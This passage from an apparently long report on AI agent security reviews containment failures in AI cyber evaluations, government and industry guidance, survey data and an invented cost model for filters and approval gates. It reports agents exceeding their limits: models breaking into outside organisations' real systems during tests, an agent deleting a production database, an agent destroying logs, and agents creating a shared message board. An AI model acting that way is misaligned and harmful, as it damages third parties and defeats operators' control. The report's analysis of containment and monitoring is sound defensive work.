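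A company investigating its own incident should therefore establish early whether the agent got past a limit or acted within its limits. If it got past one, engineers need to repair that barrier and look for others like it. If it acted within its limits, somebody has to reconsider what access the agent needs. AISI admits it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not review that decision quickly enough as the models improved. It now plans to require a specific reason for granting such access, add detailed network limits to its cyber ranges, and introduce monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test.

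The two remedies depend on each other. AISI's agents needed the internet mainly to fetch tools, and a service that delivers approved tools, much like OpenAI's package service, would have met that need. A narrow permission is clearly better than an open connection, but it protects outsiders only if the agent cannot break through the software that enforces it. In AISI's exercise, a proxy that allowed downloads but blocked new accounts, logins and posts would probably have prevented most of the 19 actions. It would also have interfered with any exercise that legitimately required an agent to log in to an outside service.

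After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its own records and found a third way for containment to fail, in which the testers wrongly believed they had cut off internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during exercises involving an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration in that environment.

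According to Defense One (2026), the models had been told in their instructions that they had no real internet access, so they treated the systems they could reach as part of the exercise. This false statement about containment may have been worse than none, because it gave the models a reason to attack whatever they found. The testers could have checked the instructions' claim before each test by running an ordinary program inside the environment that tried to contact an outside address.

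Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records among about 141,000, and the search missed some runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while preparing records for METR to review, and found a fourth incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January (Anthropic, 2026).

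## How organisations divide their effort: official guidance, surveys and spending

In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, six security agencies from five countries advised companies to assume that their agents might behave unexpectedly. In joint guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate, they told companies to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. Surveys suggest that few companies are ready to do this.

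### The six agencies' advice

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. The table gives one of their examples for each, with a relevant recommendation from the guidance.

| Category | Example | Relevant recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not just its user's | Give the agent only the access its task needs |
| Design and configuration | A support agent's permissions are checked only at start-up, so an attacker who takes over an add-on can use the old approvals to get into customer accounts | Check permission again for every request |
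| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise a system's running time turns off security updates to avoid restarts | Write explicit rules about what the agent must not do |
| Structure | A small planning fault makes agents hand unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources | Interrupt long-running tasks automatically |
| Accountability | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused the error | Log all exchanges between agents, and don't let agents write to the logs |

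The guidance lists over 100 recommended practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but it doesn't rank them. The longest list, for monitoring and auditing, has 14 items, while the one for isolation has three. A small company that ran out of money partway through the lists could have excellent logs but an agent that can still delete its customer database. The agencies' closing advice suggests starting with the practices that limit damage or make it reversible.

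Some of the practices take little effort and would have helped in cases described earlier. The agencies want a person to review any request to delete logs, which would have stopped the patching agent from destroying evidence for the insider. They also say that the people who design or run a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They advise companies to consider first whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simpler automation may be safer and some tasks aren't worth doing.

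The agencies' advice to have several agents approve actions of moderate importance is less convincing, because a second agent built on the same model may add little, as the overlap between Yang's two AI judges suggests. A fixed rule would probably be a better second check.

The strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many current uses go against it, including any coding agent that can reach a production database. The agencies note that critical infrastructure and defence organisations increasingly use agents. CISA (2026), one of the six agencies, left this restriction out of the main recommendations in its announcement and instead advised against giving agents broad or unrestricted access.

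The agencies have good reason for caution. They write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A company that can't establish how often an agent will fail can at least choose tasks where failure would do little harm. But an agent's access matters more than its task. Summarising public documents is a sensitive job if the agent also holds the company's payroll password, and paying invoices can be fairly safe if the payment system accepts only approved ones.

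### Where respondents to NIST agreed and differed

In January 2026, NIST asked companies, researchers and others for advice on the threats to agents and how to reduce them (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that worries about these threats are holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to give practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

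*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, analyses the more than 80 substantive responses in more detail. Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. They broadly saw indirect prompt injection as the greatest threat and thought that defences inside the model were not enough. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one deterministic control outside the model.

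The respondents' commercial interests explain some of their recommendations. Identity companies such as Okta wanted verifiable identities for agents, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent, wanted virtual machines. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) identifies unsafe configuration as a critical source of risk, because weak authentication or excessive access can turn a small manipulation into a broad breach. AI developers benefit from this emphasis, since customers do much of the configuring. PocketOS's token supports the Forum's point about configuration, although Railway's set-up process was also partly to blame.

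Respondents differed most over details and over how firm the guidance should be:

- **Isolation.** Many recommended sandboxes in general. Cognition argued that containers are not enough because they share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw there could let an agent out of its container, whereas a virtual machine runs its own kernel.
- **Identity.** Many respondents wanted each agent to have its own identity, but several promoted their own designs as the basis for a standard.
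- **Flexibility.** Trade associations wanted voluntary guidance. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that applying rules made for one kind of AI to another could create harm. Respondents who wanted a required layer of enforcement outside the model were asking for something firmer.
- **Access to powerful models.** The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wanted a standard credential for people allowed to use the strongest cyber capabilities. It would replace separate schemes at each AI company, such as Anthropic's verification programmes, and could spare a hospital's incident responders from applying to several companies.

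According to Cybersecurity Dive, industry groups also asked for reference implementations, which are working examples that others can copy. These would be particularly useful to small companies that can't afford to design their own controls. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest technology companies in mind could exclude small developers.

Wallsten and Lam point out that a voluntary standard may not stay voluntary for long. Courts could use it to judge whether a company was negligent, insurers could build it into their criteria, and the government could require it of suppliers. If so, the company whose identity design NIST adopts would gain a lasting advantage. NIST could reduce this risk by specifying what a control must achieve, such as cancelling an agent's access everywhere within a minute, without prescribing the design.

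### NIST's unfinished overlays and the October practices

NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to AI through *overlays*. An overlay selects the controls that matter for a particular kind of system and explains how to apply them. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. The project's new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

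NIST's work on the overlays is slow. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. When NIST last updated the project page, on 20 October, that outline was the only draft overlay there. It doesn't cover agents, so a company deploying one today has to adapt the general catalogue itself.

In the meantime, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them, with a focus on agents, on 9 November. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. A shared vocabulary should help companies compare products and report incidents, but they will still need to know which controls to install.

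NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is more practical, with ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for AI tests. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the three agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

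Several of the practices address weaknesses that the July incidents exposed. The agencies recommend discarding infrastructure after a single use and limiting communication between agents. Either measure would have made OpenAI's shared message board much harder to create. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit flaws frequently, and to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent, a standard that OpenAI's repair in early July did not meet.

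Anthropic and Microsoft had told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The October document also defines a new kind of event, the *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify. A theft through prompt injection would not mainly be a control incident, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions.

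The distinction helps explain why an incident happened, but it is a poor guide to the first hour of a response. When an agent starts copying customer records, staff may not know whether the cause is an injection, an insider or the agent's own reasoning. They should stop the agent and cancel its access whatever the cause, then classify the incident.

### Where OpenAI would put the controls

OpenAI's August 2026 guide for companies recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it is meant to limit. For example, a payment system should enforce the payment limit, and a code repository should block unsafe changes. The guide describes five places for controls. The last column applies them to the PocketOS deletion, which is not one of OpenAI's examples.

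| Place | Purpose | What it could have done at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Model and the software directing it | Guide the agent's plans and prompt it to ask for help | Told the agent to ask when a credential failed |
| Between the agent and its tools | Check each action against the task | Rejected a deletion during routine work in staging |
| The affected system or data | Enforce limits near the possible harm | Delayed every deletion by 48 hours |
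| Execution environment and network | Restrict what the agent can run and contact | Blocked the connection to the hosting company |
| Detection and response | Find unsafe activity and let people intervene | Alerted someone in time to cancel a delayed deletion |

The first control relies on the agent's cooperation and the second may rely on another model's judgement, but the third works even if both models are wrong. The alert in the last row would have been of little use without the delay.

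OpenAI separates controls that enforce a limit, such as a fixed policy that blocks unapproved destinations, from checks that only advise, such as a review model. A review model can notice that a request is ambiguous and recommend asking a person, which a fixed policy usually can't do. But the review model can be mistaken or manipulated, so OpenAI says advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

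Unlike an advisory check, Codex's Auto-review can deny an action, but its decision is still a model's judgement. A company that follows OpenAI's guide should therefore not rely on Auto-review alone to stop an agent from deleting production data.

The guide also recommends reviewing tools in combination because, for example, a command line with unrestricted network access can bypass controls on individual tools. OpenAI advises keeping any new functions added by an update switched off until the tool's owner has reviewed them.

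OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work drive people to less protected tools. When a control blocks a task, the people running the agent should learn which limit stopped it and what evidence would justify an exception.

The guide allows automated incident responses only if they are narrow and the company has approved them in advance. People should decide material or unclear cases. Preparation is important because these automated responses can start at once, while OpenAI's responders took hours in July.

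The guide ends with a checklist for security chiefs. The first step is an inventory of agents that records who is responsible for each one, its purpose, and what it can reach and do. Companies should then rank the agents by the harm they could cause, and write down likely failures before giving any agent more access. The remaining steps include testing safeguards with malicious content and making sure someone can intervene.

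OpenAI and the six agencies recommend many of the same controls but disagree about which tasks companies should give agents. The agencies would limit agents to low-risk tasks for now. OpenAI, which sells agents, wants companies to expand their use as evidence accumulates that the limits work. OpenAI's approach is reasonable for tasks whose effects a company can cap or undo, but the agencies' advice is safer for other tasks. Attackers may not have targeted an agent yet, so a few months without an incident are weak evidence that its limits work.

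### What organisations report doing

Three surveys give some idea of how many organisations follow such advice.

The first survey comes from ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff. It polled more than 3,400 people working in audit, security, privacy and related fields, and released the first results in March 2026. ISACA sells AI courses and credentials, so it benefits from reports that companies are unprepared.

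The second is the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, published in January 2026 with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells security services. It draws on responses from 804 executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector leaders in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*.

The third survey, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), comes from the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has no product to sell. It covers businesses of all sizes, charities and schools, and its fieldwork took place between August and December 2025.

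| Practice | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Any cybersecurity measures for AI | 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI | DSIT |
| A security review of AI tools before deployment | 64% (40% periodic, 24% once only) | World Economic Forum |
| People approve most AI-generated actions in advance | 36% | ISACA |
| People review selected decisions or patterns afterwards | 26% | ISACA |
| People step in only when alerted to a problem | 11% | ISACA |
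| A documented and regularly tested way to shut down or override AI | 12% | ISACA |

The gap between 64% and 24% is smaller than it looks, because the World Economic Forum mostly asked leaders with an interest in cybersecurity, while the UK survey includes many tiny firms. The UK figure also counts businesses that are only considering AI and may have nothing to protect yet. About 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, according to *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary by the government-backed business site nibusinessinfo. Since 24% of that group had security measures for AI, the share among all businesses was about 7%. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that a third of the businesses interested in AI had no plans to introduce such measures.

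More organisations now review AI tools before deploying them. In the World Economic Forum's previous survey, only 37% assessed the security of their AI tools. But the 24% that review a tool once are exposed when its supplier updates it, and a review doesn't by itself limit what the tool can do.

The ISACA figure of 12% for a tested shutdown process is the most worrying. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that another 39% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process. Some of them may work in departments that wouldn't know. Among the other 61%, about 20% (12 ÷ 61) had a process that their organisation tests regularly, which is still low for something a company might need in an emergency.

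In the same poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought they could do it within an hour. An hour may be fast enough to stop a chatbot that gives bad advice, but PocketOS lost its database in seconds. Only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

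Written policies are more common than this kind of preparation. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. A policy can assign responsibility for stopping an agent, but organisations need a drill to find out whether the person responsible has the password to do it.

Few of the Claude Code testers refused a dangerous command, so the 36% who said that people approve most AI actions in advance may be less protected than they think. ISACA's question also covers AI in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of employees who check a chatbot's draft before sending it.

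All three surveys predate the July incidents, and none of these results is specific to agents. The results don't show how many companies keep an inventory of their agents, restrict what each agent can access or monitor it while it works. They also don't show how organisations divide their spending between blocking attacks, detecting them and limiting the damage.

Even a good spending survey might understate the effort organisations put into runtime constraints. Companies receive invoices for filters and monitoring tools, but runtime constraints often take engineers' time, such as the days spent replacing one powerful token with several narrow ones, and make systems less convenient for users. A company could do a great deal to limit its agents with almost none of that work appearing in its security budget. Published figures for individual controls, such as OpenAI's 20% extra computing for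 monitoring, also leave out most of this work.

### An invented example: a filter and an approval gate

Without good data on spending, a company has to make its own estimate of what each control is worth. All the dollar figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company's agent faces 100 attacks a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected yearly loss is

100 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $1,000,000.

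The company can buy a filter that halves the number of successful attacks. It can also add an approval gate that holds large transactions for review, which reduces the loss from each successful attack to $20,000.

| Controls | Successful attacks | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Filter only | 2.5 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Gate only | 5 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
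| Both | 2.5 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

On its own, the filter saves $500,000 a year. With the gate in place, the filter saves only $50,000, because each attack it stops would have done much less damage. If the filter costs $60,000 a year, it is worth buying only if there is no gate. The gate also saves less when the filter is already there, but it still saves $450,000.

The gate has its own costs. Suppose the agent takes 50,000 actions a year and the gate holds 5% of them, or 2,500. If each review takes four minutes of an employee's time at $90 an hour, the reviews cost $15,000. If each held action waits two hours and each hour of delay costs the business $10, delays add $50,000. The $65,000 total is small compared with the savings. But if the gate held every action, reviews and delays would cost $1.3 million, more than the company would lose with no controls at all.

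The example also assumes that reviewers always stop a large fraudulent transaction. Suppose they refuse only 13.6% of them, the rate at which the Claude Code testers refused a dangerous command. The average loss per success would then be

0.136 × $20,000 + 0.864 × $200,000 ≈ $175,500,

and the expected yearly loss with the gate alone would be about $878,000. The filter would again be worth about $439,000. If the reviewers refused 89%, the rate at which Claude Code's auto mode blocked the same commands, the yearly loss would be $199,000. These rates come from coding sessions and might not apply to payments, but they make clear how much the gate's value depends on the reviewer. A company should therefore test its reviewers with planted fraudulent requests before it decides to do without a filter.

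Attackers will adapt to both controls. If they find wording that evades the filter, the success rate may return to 5%, and the filter will save nothing. If they discover that the gate ignores payments under $20,000, they can split a $200,000 theft into payments below that threshold. A daily limit on the total, enforced by the payment system, would stop this without relying on a person to notice it, though it would also delay genuine payments on busy days.

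In the same calculation, monitoring that recovered 45% of the loss, the share frozen or intercepted after the Binance theft, would save $450,000 a year with no other controls, but only $22,500 with a working filter and gate. This estimate doesn't carry over to stolen data, because freezing an account doesn't make leaked information private again.

Averages are also a poor guide to harm that a company can't survive or undo. Even with the filter, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. If one success would expose every patient's medical records, halving the number of successes is not enough, so the agent shouldn't have access to all the records at once.

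The 5% success rate is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on unknown attackers and can change quickly. The loss per success is easier to investigate. A company can list what its agent is able to pay, delete or disclose without anyone else's approval, then estimate the cost of the worst item.
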